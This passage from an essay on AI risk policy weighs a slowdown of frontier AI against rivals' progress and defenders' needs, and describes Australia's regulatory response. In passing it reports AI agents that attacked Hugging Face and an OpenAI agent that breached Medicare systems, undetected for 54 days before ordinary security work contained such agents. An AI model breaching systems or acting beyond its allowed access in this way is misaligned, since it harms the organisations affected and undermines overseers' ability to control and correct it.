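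In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called for a slowdown, a weaker demand than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants. The inequality above supports a slowdown if developers can make detection and containment faster but need time to do so. Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would give them a chance to catch up, but the delay would achieve very little if nobody used it for this work.

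The most familiar objection to slowing down is that rivals will not, which can make waiting the worse choice, as in the earlier invented example. OpenAI predicts that others will soon match its models, which strengthens this objection to a pause by one company. The prediction is also a reason to seek an agreement that covers everyone, though that would be harder to reach and enforce.

Slowing down could also hold back defenders. Hugging Face needed a capable model to understand the attack, and the safety rules on commercial models hindered it, though the company said it was not arguing against such rules. If criminals already have strong models, delaying better ones for everyone may leave their victims worse off. This is a good argument against restricting defensive tools, but a much weaker one for rushing to train the next frontier model, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came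 from that kind of work.

People who expect AI to remain an ordinary technology object to the burden of precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures applies more to a compulsory halt than to a two-month delay. The incidents give these critics some support, because ordinary security work contained the agents. But the same work had failed a week earlier, and nobody can predict which failure will cause serious harm.

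Australia has chosen regulation over a general slowdown. In November its government accepted every recommendation of a review that followed the Medicare breach. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, says that AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and security incidents immediately, and that a new regulator will assess models independently and be able to impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently choose whether to disclose breaches by their agents, and both have said they would welcome a duty to report them.

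A duty to report can shorten the month that OpenAI waited after finding the Medicare breach, but not the 54 days before it found the breach. Another of the review's 18 recommendations would make it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to stop an AI model from causing harm, which would give companies a reason to look for problems before anyone gets hurt. The threat of prosecution works only if courts still exist after the harm. They might not after the catastrophe at the top of the ranking, so the independent assessments matter more for that risk.
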